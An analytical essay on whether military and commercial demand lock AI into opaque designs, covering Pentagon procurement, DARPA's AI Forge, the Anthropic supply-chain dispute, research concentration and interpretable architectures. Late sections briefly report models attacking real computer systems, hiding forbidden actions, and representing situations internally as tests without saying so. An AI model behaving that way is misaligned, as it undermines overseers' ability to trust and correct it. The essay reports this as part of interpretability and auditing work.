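The demand for modular systems is more helpful to safety because it makes models easier to replace. An office could replace an opaque model with a more interpretable one that accepted the same inputs and produced the same kind of output. Modularity would help less with a change in how people use AI, since replacing one agent with another is much simpler than going back to a process in which people approve each step.

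### AI Forge

A second American signal suggests almost the opposite. Breaking Defense reported in *How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'* that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA to lead a research programme into why models produce particular outputs, which even developers often cannot explain. DARPA runs the resulting programme, AI Forge, with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works on testing AI.

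DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's June 2026 report, sets 15 research challenges, five each in interpretability, control and robustness against attack. It follows a January workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. According to the report, these problems are underfunded because private industry does not focus on work without immediate commercial payoff. DARPA has an interest in saying so, since a funding gap justifies its programme, and AI companies do publish research on all three subjects. But the claim is consistent with the lock-in argument, which implies that work will be underfunded when its sponsor cannot easily sell the benefits.

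Some of the challenges would affect how developers build a system. One is to build models that recognise the limits of their competence and stop to ask for guidance when the stakes are high. This ability is meant to be part of the model, on the grounds that controls added from outside are brittle. Another is to build secure "sandboxes" that limit an agent's actions, permissions and access to information, on the assumption that the agent may not be trustworthy. These would be bounded designs in the full sense, with limits that hold even if the model behaves badly.

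Much of the programme would instead make it easier to keep using today's designs. One interpretability challenge is to find the causes of a failure without access to the model's internals. DARPA also wants to complement commercial work, and hopes companies will eventually invest in the same research. Good tools for examining transformers would make transformers safer, but they would also give buyers one less reason to look for other designs.

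The report leaves little room for safety measures that reduce performance. It asks for sandboxes that guarantee containment "without degrading mission effectiveness", and for ways to correct an agent during a mission without making it perform worse. It puts military need ahead of caution on continual learning, in which a system keeps adjusting itself to new data after deployment. This could help a drone cope with an enemy's new tactics. The report holds that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to protect the process against manipulation. A system that keeps changing is harder to predict, and the evidence from its last certification gradually stops applying.

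The two signals carry very different weight:

| | Strategy memorandum | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 January 2026 | Report published June 2026 |
| Authority | Orders from the Secretary of War | Research programme for universities |
| Money | Applies across a department with $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI in fiscal 2026 | Typically $750,000 to $3 million per project |
| Main demand | Newest models, quickly and for any lawful use | Interpretability, control and robustness |
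| Effect on purchases | Sets criteria and contract terms | None directly |

The figures for individual projects come from DARPA's request for information, which allows for larger awards and projects of up to a year. The figure for the Department's budget comes from Lugo and Davis. AI Forge would need to fund about 45 projects at $3 million each to spend 1 percent of that budget. In August 2026, after the memorandum's deadline for new contract language had passed, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* reported 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

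A government can reasonably deploy AI now and fund research to make it safer later. Both policies come from the same administration and cite the same Action Plan. But if lock-in is a real danger, their order is a problem, because three million military and civilian staff are to get today's leading models straight away, while research that might favour different models has barely begun.

### The dispute with Anthropic

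The demand for "any lawful use" led to a lawsuit. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept contractual bans on using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

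Anthropic challenged the decision in the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia. On 25 September the court upheld the decision by two votes to one, finding that the Department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). But a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

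On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. The September decision is still the latest ruling on the designation.

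The dispute is mainly about permitted uses. Anthropic could sell the same model with or without the two bans. The Pentagon's other suppliers also build large neural networks trained in broadly similar ways, so excluding one company does little to change the kind of AI the armed forces buy.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That ability also lets a developer correct a fault or withdraw a dangerous version. A buyer can have good reasons to distrust a supplier that could change a weapon's behaviour during a war. But if buyers come to treat every limit that a supplier controls as a threat, companies will have less reason to design such limits into their systems. Anthropic argues more broadly that the decision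 exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

The effect on civilian AI may be small if companies keep their military products separate. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's advice to contractors, describes a conflict between "any lawful use" and the safety limits common in commercial products, and mentions selling two versions as a possible response. Developers can already release the same model with different safeguards, so they could loosen the military version's restrictions without changing the civilian one or adopting a new architecture or training method.

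### What Britain asks for

Britain's Ministry of Defence describes its needs differently from the Pentagon. Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that each system's design include ways to achieve this. A 2024 directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, gives the teams that develop and buy AI more detailed instructions for applying the policy.

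This is much closer than the American memorandum to a request for an interpretable design, but the wording is flexible. An operator who knows when a targeting system tends to fail might have an "appropriate" understanding of it, even if nobody knows how its network works. The same policy describes complete transparency as neither desirable nor practicable. Britain also buys far less military equipment than the United States, so a company is more likely to write extra documents for a British contract than to build a different kind of model.

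Still, the British policy is evidence that military needs don't inevitably push designs towards opacity. Commanders have to rely on these systems when their own soldiers' lives are at stake, and AI Forge asks for understandable and controllable AI for much the same reason. But the armed forces have mostly not refused to buy systems that lack those qualities.

### Could an armed force play the Navy's part today?

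The Navy influenced reactors so strongly partly because they had no civilian market when it started. Ruttan traces several commercial technologies, including nuclear power, computers and aircraft, largely to military research and purchasing. Mowery (2010), in *Military R&D and Innovation*, notes that the ways armed forces influence innovation have since changed significantly. According to Defense Media Network, after the Cold War the US government went very quickly from driving technology to being a minor user of it, at least in quantity and spending.

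Military budgets for AI are small compared with private investment. The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025 and $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI together in fiscal 2026. The strategy memorandum says the Department will rely on "the hundreds of billions in private sector capital investment" in American AI. Even if that meant only $200 billion, the 2026 request would be less than 7 percent as large. The request also covers flying drones and underwater vehicles, so the part that could influence the design of a leading language model is much smaller.

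A small share of the market could still matter in a close race. In the worked example of Arthur's model, where the two technologies started level, a small shift in the mix of buyers made technology A almost certain to win. But today's neural networks already have an enormous lead, and a buyer with a few percent of the market could do little to reverse it. The Pentagon asks for the latest commercial models within 30 days, so it is spending its money on the technology companies have already chosen, not trying to reverse that lead.

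The government's influence extends beyond what it spends, because it can bar contractors from using a supplier's product in government work. Contractors with many civilian customers might then drop the product entirely to avoid running two systems. So far the Pentagon has used this power to influence which uses are permitted. It could also use it to demand interpretable or bounded designs, and a large group of contractors would have to respond.

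An armed force could come closest to the Navy's role where it needs something that civilian buyers do not yet want much. A drone that has lost its radio link must run on a small onboard computer and act without outside instructions or approval. That might favour small, specialised systems, which are easier to test than a general agent, but it could equally favour systems that act on their own and keep learning in the field. Continual learning is the requirement most like the submarine's small core, because it meets a military need, AI Forge already accepts its risks, and companies could use it commercially once someone else had paid to make it work.

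## What investors and customers ask for

Commercial demand has more influence than military demand on which AI designs lead, because armed forces mostly buy models that companies developed for other customers. Investors and customers rarely ask for a particular architecture or training method. They pay for AI that earns revenue early, handles many kinds of tasks, answers cheaply and works with little supervision, and some designs do these things much better than others.

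### How demand selects a design

An investor who wants a 20 percent annual return values $1 billion arriving in five years at about $400 million today. A safer design that reaches the market five years after its rival would have to earn about two and a half times as much to be equally attractive, even if everyone were sure it would work.

A general model spreads the cost of development over many uses. A company that spends $1 billion on a model with one use has to recover all of it from that use, while a model with 100 uses needs to bring in only $10 million from each. Narayanan and Kapoor, in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describe the history of computing as a ladder on which each step reduces the work needed to make a computer do something new. Language models, for example, have made translation software almost trivial to build. But general methods have not replaced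 ordinary programming inside products. The recommendation systems of social media companies still include about a million lines of code around the AI models. Customers buy the whole product, so a company can put limits in that surrounding software even when the model is general.

A service that gives a billion answers a day pays an extra $365 million a year if each answer costs a tenth of a cent more. This is a strong argument against adding a second system to check the first. But cost pressure can also help safety, because it rewards small models, which are probably easier to study. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer weights, thanks to careful selection of its training data.

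The demand for unattended work probably weakens human control the most. Suppose an agent does a task for $2 of computing, and an employee who costs $60 an hour spends half an hour checking the result. Checking is $30 of the $32 total, so a supplier that eliminates it saves the customer far more than one that makes the computing free. Narayanan and Kapoor call the wish to remove people from such processes an "ever-present temptation" that makes systems harder to follow and control. They expect the resulting errors to discourage companies from going too far. That seems right for errors that cost the company money, but it may not be for other errors.

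### Data centres and long leases

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The count covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some unrelated items. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* puts planned 2026 capital spending at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. These plans total up to $740 billion, about 55 times what the Pentagon requested for autonomy and AI. Stanford HAI reports that the world's computing capacity for AI has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

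A performance penalty is the capability, speed or money that a developer gives up by choosing a safer design. When fixed costs are high, even a small penalty can take away a large share of profit. Suppose a company has a long lease on a data centre, pays $1 billion a year in rent and earns $1.5 billion from the models it runs there. A safer design that runs on the same chips but produces 10 percent fewer answers would bring in $1.35 billion at the same prices. The rent would stay the same, so profit would fall by 30 percent, from $500 million to $350 million.

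The leases favour heavy computing more than they favour transformers. A building on a 30-year lease will outlast several generations of chips, and an interpretable neural network could use the same power and cooling. Building owners would be less likely to welcome a design that needed very little computing, since it would leave expensive buildings empty. But if demand for AI fell short of expectations, owners would have spare capacity to rent out cheaply, and unusual designs would become easier to test.

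The spending also shows that technology companies can wait for returns. The Next Web reports that the building boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their businesses bring in. But they may not wait as long for returns on an unproven approach as on one they already know.

### Why companies neglect alternatives

Daron Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011) offers one explanation of why companies do too little research on technologies that might replace today's. Kortum's *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* (2012) illustrates it with electric cars. An inventor who improved the electric car before many people wanted one would earn little at first. By the time the market grew, somebody else would probably have a better version. Society would still benefit because later inventions built on the early one, but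 the inventor would earn nothing from that.

Kortum's simplified version of the model gives the share of research that goes to the alternative, provided it attracts any:

share = ((z − 1)p − r) / (zq)

Here p is the yearly chance that the alternative takes over, r is the return investors require, z is how much easier progress is on the alternative, and q is the number of innovations a year if everyone works on the current technology.

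Suppose progress on a safer AI design is twice as easy because few people have worked on it (z = 2), and the design has a 10 percent chance each year of replacing the current one. If investors want a 5 percent return and innovations arrive every four years on average (q = 0.25), companies put 10 percent of their research into the safer design. If innovations arrive twice as often, the share falls to 5 percent because rivals overtake each invention sooner. If investors instead want a 10 percent return, the share falls to zero. A planner who discounted the future at 5 percent would put all the research into the safer design in each case. This extreme result depends on the model's assumption that extra research never becomes less productive.

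The model covers alternatives that buyers will eventually want. Buyers may never want a safer design if it mainly prevents harm to people who did not choose the technology. With the model's original numbers, private research on such a design stops once its yearly chance of replacing the current one is 5 percent or less.

Kortum doubts that the fear of being overtaken is what holds alternatives back. He suspects that research has increasing returns, because researchers learn from one another and so attract others. On his view, electric cars suffered because too few people worked on batteries. If he is right, paying one team to develop a safer design might achieve very little even where paying fifty would succeed.

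*The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017) showed that competition can also distort research, because companies may race to finish easy projects when harder ones would be worth more. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) gives the example of a pandemic in which a vaccine is worth 10 and a treatment drug is worth 6, and whichever is invented first halves the value of the other. Inventing the vaccine and then the drug is therefore worth 10 + 3 = 13, while the reverse order is worth 6 + 5 = 11.

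Suppose a company working alone needs ten years on average to find the vaccine and five to find the drug. Each company keeps the full value of what it invents and discounts the future at 5 percent a year. With no competitors, a company would start with the vaccine. If three companies all worked on the vaccine, each could expect to earn 3.65, but one that switched to the drug could expect 3.71. The others have the same reason to switch. Once all three are working on the drug, each can expect only 3.16, but none would gain by being the only one to go back to the vaccine.

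A quick improvement to an AI product is like the drug, and a safer design that takes years is like the vaccine. The model predicts that racing gets worse as a field becomes more profitable, because profits attract competitors. Hopenhayn and Squintani's *On the Direction of Innovation* similarly finds that competition draws too many researchers into "hot" areas, which may offer only small, easy improvements.

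The Covid-19 pandemic gives some idea of how much racing matters. Bryan and colleagues estimated that 74 percent more companies would have worked on vaccines in the first half of 2020 if a planner had assigned projects to benefit society. Most of that gap disappeared when they assumed that companies could collect the full social value of their inventions. Racing was a problem, but companies' inability to charge for wider benefits was a larger one. The same is probably true of AI safety, since many of the people it protects are not customers.

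Bryan and Lemus found that companies work on difficult inventions, not just quick projects, when they can keep more of the value. The leading AI companies' efforts to build systems that can do almost any job may be an example.

### Is AI research becoming narrower?

Klinger and colleagues looked for signs of this neglect in published research. They downloaded 1.84 million papers from arXiv, an online archive where researchers post work before peer review, covering the period up to August 2020. They picked out the AI papers by category and vocabulary, then used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, to sort the abstracts into topics. After removing generic topics they had more than 550, and they measured diversity in three ways:

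- Balance is how evenly the papers cover the topics.
- Weitzman diversity is how different the topics are from one another, however few papers each one has.
- Rao-Stirling diversity combines the two, so it is highest when papers cover very different topics evenly.

If a field with two completely different topics shifts from an even split to 90 percent of papers on one topic, its Rao-Stirling diversity falls from 0.5 to 0.18, but its Weitzman diversity stays the same.

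Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. Weitzman diversity generally levelled off earlier. The researchers got mostly similar results when they used a different definition of AI papers, another topic model, or equal numbers of papers from each year, though some versions showed a decline at the end. So the study found that growth in diversity had stopped and had perhaps begun to reverse, which is a weaker finding than its title suggests.

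The difference between companies and other institutions is also uncertain. In repeated samples of 1,000 papers, work involving companies was less diverse on every measure. But when the researchers compared 188 organisations and allowed for how much each one published, only five of their 18 estimates showed a statistically significant difference at the 5 percent level, all five indicating that companies were narrower. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft, though estimates for individual organisations are very uncertain. Being at the centre of the field may narrow an institution's research as much as being a company does.

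Companies devoted a larger share of their papers than other researchers did to recommendation systems, advertising and computing with GPUs, and a smaller share to symbolic methods, health and the ethical and legal effects of AI. *Understanding Teams and Productivity in Information Retrieval Research (2000-2018)* (2024) found a similar pattern in research on search, where companies tended to study particular platforms and commercial applications. In Klinger and colleagues' data, papers involving companies also received about twice as many citations as others, even after adjusting for age and topic. That could mean companies lead other researchers towards their own interests, or just that their papers are more useful. The study could not establish which, and it missed any research that companies kept secret.

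Newer data mostly suggest that AI research has become more concentrated. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, examined 494,311 AI papers published in conferences and journals between 1990 and 2021. Attention was spread more and more evenly across 150 topics until around 2012, then less and less evenly. That turning point is about five years earlier than the one Klinger's team found, but both studies suggest that AI research was no longer becoming more varied by the end of the 2010s.

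Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, measured how much pairs of papers overlapped in words and technical terms. Computer science papers became steadily more alike between 2015 and 2025, while the overlap in physics and mathematics hardly changed. The researchers attribute the trend to the field's concentration on deep learning and generative AI. Part of it could be due to format, since computer science papers have also adopted a more standard structure. In biomedicine, much of the apparent convergence came from standard passages about subjects such as licences.

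*Paper Espresso* (2026) concludes the opposite, that AI research is "broadening, not converging". It reports a steady supply of new topics and a stable entropy of about 7.9 bits, equivalent to the variety of about 240 equally common topics. These findings are a good reason to doubt that research is still narrowing, but stable entropy is not evidence that it is broadening.

The concentration is much clearer among developers of the leading systems. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable AI models in 2025. Companies alone produced 87 of them, or 91.6 percent, and universities alone produced one. The list includes models chosen for state-of-the-art results, which favours organisations that can afford a lot of computing. Stanford HAI also reports that developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code, which makes it hard for outsiders to reproduce the methods.

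Universities still write most AI papers. Of the 28,370 papers from 2025 whose institutions Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) could identify in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, about 65 percent came from universities alone and 9 percent from companies alone. A university researcher can therefore still propose an alternative design, but will probably need a company to build it at full size. There may also be fewer specialists available to work on alternatives. Eastwood reports in *Study: Industry now dominates AI research* that about 70 percent of people with AI doctorates were taking jobs in industry by 2023, up from 20 percent two decades earlier.

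### Does less variety mean less safety?

These studies measure what papers are about, so they provide fairly little evidence about the safety of designs. Researchers could study hundreds of topics using the same opaque architecture, or only a few topics that all concern interpretable networks. In image generation, for example, *Paper Espresso* reports that researchers working on diffusion models, which turn random noise into images, have been replacing U-Nets, an older type of network, with transformers. The field is losing some architectural variety, but a measure that treats diffusion models as one topic would barely register the change.

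Narrower research can even include more work on safety. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) analysed more than 100,000 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found a shift towards safety, controllability, agents, and models that handle several kinds of data. Klinger and colleagues found that companies published relatively more than universities on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. Companies have an interest in that problem because such failures can damage their products.

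The companies' neglect of symbolic methods is more relevant to lock-in, because they include some of the most readable designs. But a better test would be to measure how much money and computing go into interpretable and bounded designs, and whether their share is falling.

### When customers pay for reliability

Customers who make high-stakes decisions often choose simple models. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime, insurance risk or child maltreatment. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, usually regression, which adds up a few weighted factors. The review found no transformers. They give safety as a major reason, because complex models are hard to test for every situation that might arise.

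The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It based its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This factor made the tool look good on past records but was useless for warning doctors about cases they had not yet recognised. Such a mistake is much easier to find in a short list of factors than in a large neural network.

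This is good evidence that opaque designs do not win every market. But these institutions predict outcomes from a modest number of facts about a person, and a simple model may be almost as accurate as a complex one for that task. Regression cannot write software or hold a conversation, so customers who want those things have no equally capable interpretable option. Some institutions may also have kept old methods because of regulation or habit. Their spending does little to develop interpretable alternatives to language models, since improving an insurer's regression does not help build one. Simple models can also make bad decisions, and the review, *Against Predictive Optimization*, criticizes the use of predictions to make decisions about people.

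In the market for driverless cars, customers and regulators can also reward safety. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies and find that commercial success went with caution. Waymo expanded conservatively and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Tesla faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Four companies are a small sample, but Cruise's loss of its licence convincingly explains part of the pattern.

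Still, companies were rewarded for avoiding crashes, not for understandable designs. A company could avoid crashes with an opaque network and a lot of testing. Demand for reliability helps interpretable or bounded designs only when they are a cheaper way to achieve it.

### Harms that buyers notice

The essay contrasts transport with social media, where companies put less emphasis on safety and regulators were slow to act. People can usually trace a crash to a vehicle, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. It is much harder to show that a recommendation system harmed someone, and researchers still disagree about the effects. Other uses of AI fall somewhere between these cases:

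| Harm | Does the buyer notice? |
|---|---|
| Frequent wrong answers | Yes, because staff have to correct them |
| An agent deletes the buyer's files | Yes, after it happens |
| A tool works in tests but not in practice | Often late, as with the sepsis tool |
| A driverless car injures someone | Yes, through lawsuits, publicity and regulators |
| A criminal uses a model to write scam emails | Rarely, because the victims are other people |
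| A recommendation system harms some users | Often not, because the cause is hard to prove |

Buyers also tend to overlook rare failures, even very serious ones. Suppose an agent causes major damage once in every 100,000 tasks. A business that gives it 1,000 tasks a year would see such a failure about once a century, so it would have little reason to pay for a safer design. But if 10,000 businesses each use the agent that much, there would be about 100 such failures a year.

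Much of that damage may fall on people outside those businesses. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman show that companies adopt a new technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage it causes. In their model, society learns about the risks over time, so the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually. If the damage grows in proportion to the productivity gains, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, but the larger gains encourage individual businesses to adopt it sooner.

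## Interpretable networks and what they cost

Funders can crowd out an interpretable design only if someone could have built a competitive one. Companies can also build an opaque system and use separate tools to explain it. Those tools would work on whichever design wins, so the better they get, the less it matters if interpretable designs lose.

### Short rules for high-stakes decisions

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that people should use readable models for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. One of her examples is predicting whether police will arrest someone again after release from jail. American courts widely use COMPAS, a commercial tool that relies on more than 130 factors and whose owner keeps the formula secret. An algorithm called CORELS found a much shorter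 model:

1. Predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20.
2. Otherwise, predict an arrest for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences.
3. Otherwise, predict an arrest for anyone with more than three earlier offences.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The two models were about equally accurate on records from Broward County, Florida.

CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

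share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must lower the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. The number of possible lists is enormous, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS find the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

A short model also reduces the chance of data-entry errors. If court staff mistype 1 percent of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73 percent chance of at least one error, while a form with three entries has a 3 percent chance. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes determined bail outcomes.

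Rudin's claim that accuracy need not suffer applies mainly to structured data, meaning tables of facts that are each meaningful on their own, such as age or number of offences. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1 percent. Being able to read the models helped much more, because it let the team find and correct faults in the data. Rudin also points out that when DARPA announced its explainable AI programme, it had no data behind its chart showing accuracy falling as models became easier to explain.

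Rudin is sceptical of explaining an opaque model with another model. If the explanation matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original. An explanation that matches in 90 percent of cases is wrong in the other 10 percent, and even a close match can give the wrong reasons. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data she used, so an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the predictions even though the model never used race.

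Several of Rudin's observations fit the lock-in argument well. A company can charge for a secret formula but not for rules that anyone can copy, and it does not bear the harm when an error in the formula keeps someone in prison longer. Researchers learn deep learning but not how to build readable models, and standard software offers little help with them. However, COMPAS is not a neural network but a formula that experts designed by hand, and Rudin thinks people could probably understand it if its owner published it. The case is therefore good evidence that buyers accept secrecy even when an equally accurate open model exists, but weak evidence that neural networks have displaced readable designs.

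Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. A milder rule would require companies to report how accurate a readable model could be, which would at least force them to try building one.

Her argument is hard to apply to language models. An age of 19 means the same thing in every record, but the word "bank" means different things in different sentences, and no short list of factors can predict the next word of an arbitrary text. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, though she believes designers can build some kinds of readability into image models without losing accuracy. An interpretable language model will almost certainly have to be a large neural network, so its designers need to find a way for people to examine it piece by piece.

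### Removing most of the connections

A neuron in an ordinary network often responds to several things that seem unrelated. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and makes the concepts share them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to prevent this at OpenAI by giving each neuron very few connections. Their method has four steps:

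1. They train a transformer on Python code. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer and fewer until, in the sparsest networks, about one in 1,000 remains.
2. They pick a simple task with two possible answers, such as whether to close a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. They wrote 20 such tasks.
3. A program looks for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that can still do the task. It switches off neurons and other components by fixing each at its average value. What remains must reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent.
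4. They count the connections in the circuit and repeat the search in an ordinary network that predicts code equally well.

The circuits in the sparse networks were about 16 times smaller on average. As a further check, Gao and colleagues switched off only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed.

The quotation-mark circuit has just nine connections. Near the start of the network, one neuron activates at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention component uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where the network predicts a matching mark.

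Another circuit determines whether the network closes one square bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets among 20 tokens average 0.1, but among 80 tokens they average only 0.025, less than the 0.05 from a single bracket among 20. The researchers therefore predicted that the network would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

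These are impressive explanations of very small skills. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a working day studying each by hand. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could have traced the circuit without already knowing the task.

A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined individual weights. It found that people could interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse networks, far more than in ordinary ones. That supports the basic idea, though one weight can contribute to many circuits and do something different in each.

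### A penalty of 100 to 1,000 times

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary networks of similar ability, to train and to use. An answer that costs a tenth of a cent from an ordinary model would cost between ten cents and a dollar from a sparse one. Gao and colleagues think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

Some of the penalty arises because the method is immature. Many neurons stop doing anything useful during training, and the team's training software could not yet use the faster routines it wrote for sparse calculations. Hardware also contributes, because scattered weights generally cannot use the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100 chip, those units can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while all the other units together can do only about 60 trillion.

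Gao and colleagues argue that a chip made for sparse networks would not remove the disadvantage, because it would need extra wiring to carry each weight to the right place, leaving less room for the circuits that do the arithmetic. If they are right, the hardware lottery explains only part of the gap, and physics accounts for the rest, which earlier funding would not have closed. They do not estimate how large each part is.

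The gap is also much bigger than the twentyfold gap in the earlier catch-up example. At the same rates of improvement, catching up would take 13 to 20 years, or about three to four years if AI doubled the speed of research only on sparse networks. A company would have to want a sparse network very badly to fund the research needed to catch up.

When Gao and colleagues enlarged a sparse network but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it predicted code better and its circuits became smaller. But they had trouble keeping networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also say that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case a bigger budget would not solve the problem.

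### A language model that reports its concepts

The start-up Guide Labs has built a much larger model around a less demanding kind of interpretability. *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduces a language model with eight billion weights, designed to link every token it produces to the relevant parts of the input, to concepts people can understand and to its training data. Users can also strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining the model. Guide Labs expects such adjustments to replace thousands of the examples developers otherwise use for safety training.

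The company trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens and reports performance "within range" of models trained on two to seven times as much, or about 2.7 to 9.5 trillion tokens. That is far better than a penalty of 100 times or more. But the comparison mixes the effects of the design and the training data, so it does not show how much of any difference comes from making the model readable. A better test would be to train two models of the same size on the same data, one with the readable parts and one without.

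Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) disputes the assumption that interpretability is a "tax" on performance. The company trained models with budgets that differed by a factor of about 1,000 and found that capability and interpretability both improved as the budgets grew. This is encouraging but does not rule out a tax, because an interpretable model could stay 10 percent behind an ordinary one at every budget while both kept improving. Sparse networks also improved on both measures while remaining extremely expensive.

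It is also unclear how much of Steerling is readable. A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, describes it as a fairly standard text-diffusion model with an added layer that breaks its final internal state into concepts just before the model chooses a token. Training appears to push that layer towards human-labelled concepts. The writer worries that the model could learn to display the right concepts without using them to make decisions.

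Changing a concept can change the output, which is some evidence against this, because a purely decorative concept would have no effect. But it doesn't show that the concepts account for everything that matters. If the post's description is right, users could learn that the concept "medical risk" contributed to a word, but not how the earlier layers arrived at that concept. Steerling would then be much cheaper than a sparse network partly because it explains less.

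Guide Labs offers a version of Steerling by invitation as a research preview. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes this version as the first inherently interpretable AI platform. The company raised enough money to train a model with billions of weights, so funders have not shut out interpretable designs completely.

### Explaining ordinary models afterwards

The leading companies mostly try to understand the models they already have. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, once wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him that interpretability research was on the right track and had "a real chance of success". *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported in December 2026 that the company's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of a network's mechanisms but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within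 six to 18 months.

A complete account had proved difficult, and practical needs had become more urgent. Anthropic has had to investigate cases where its models attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. Its newest models can also solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes it more useful to inspect their internal activity directly. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Smith and colleagues reported in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

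Translating internal activity into text is one of the more successful methods. As a model processes a passage, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to work as a pair. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to recover the original numbers from the description alone:

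activation → description → reconstructed activation

Training rewards the pair for reconstructing the original closely. Leaving important information out of a description makes this harder, so the descriptions tend to become more informative.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test, but its written output did not mention this. In a separate experiment, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with the tool did better than those using the comparison methods, and could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the misbehaviour.

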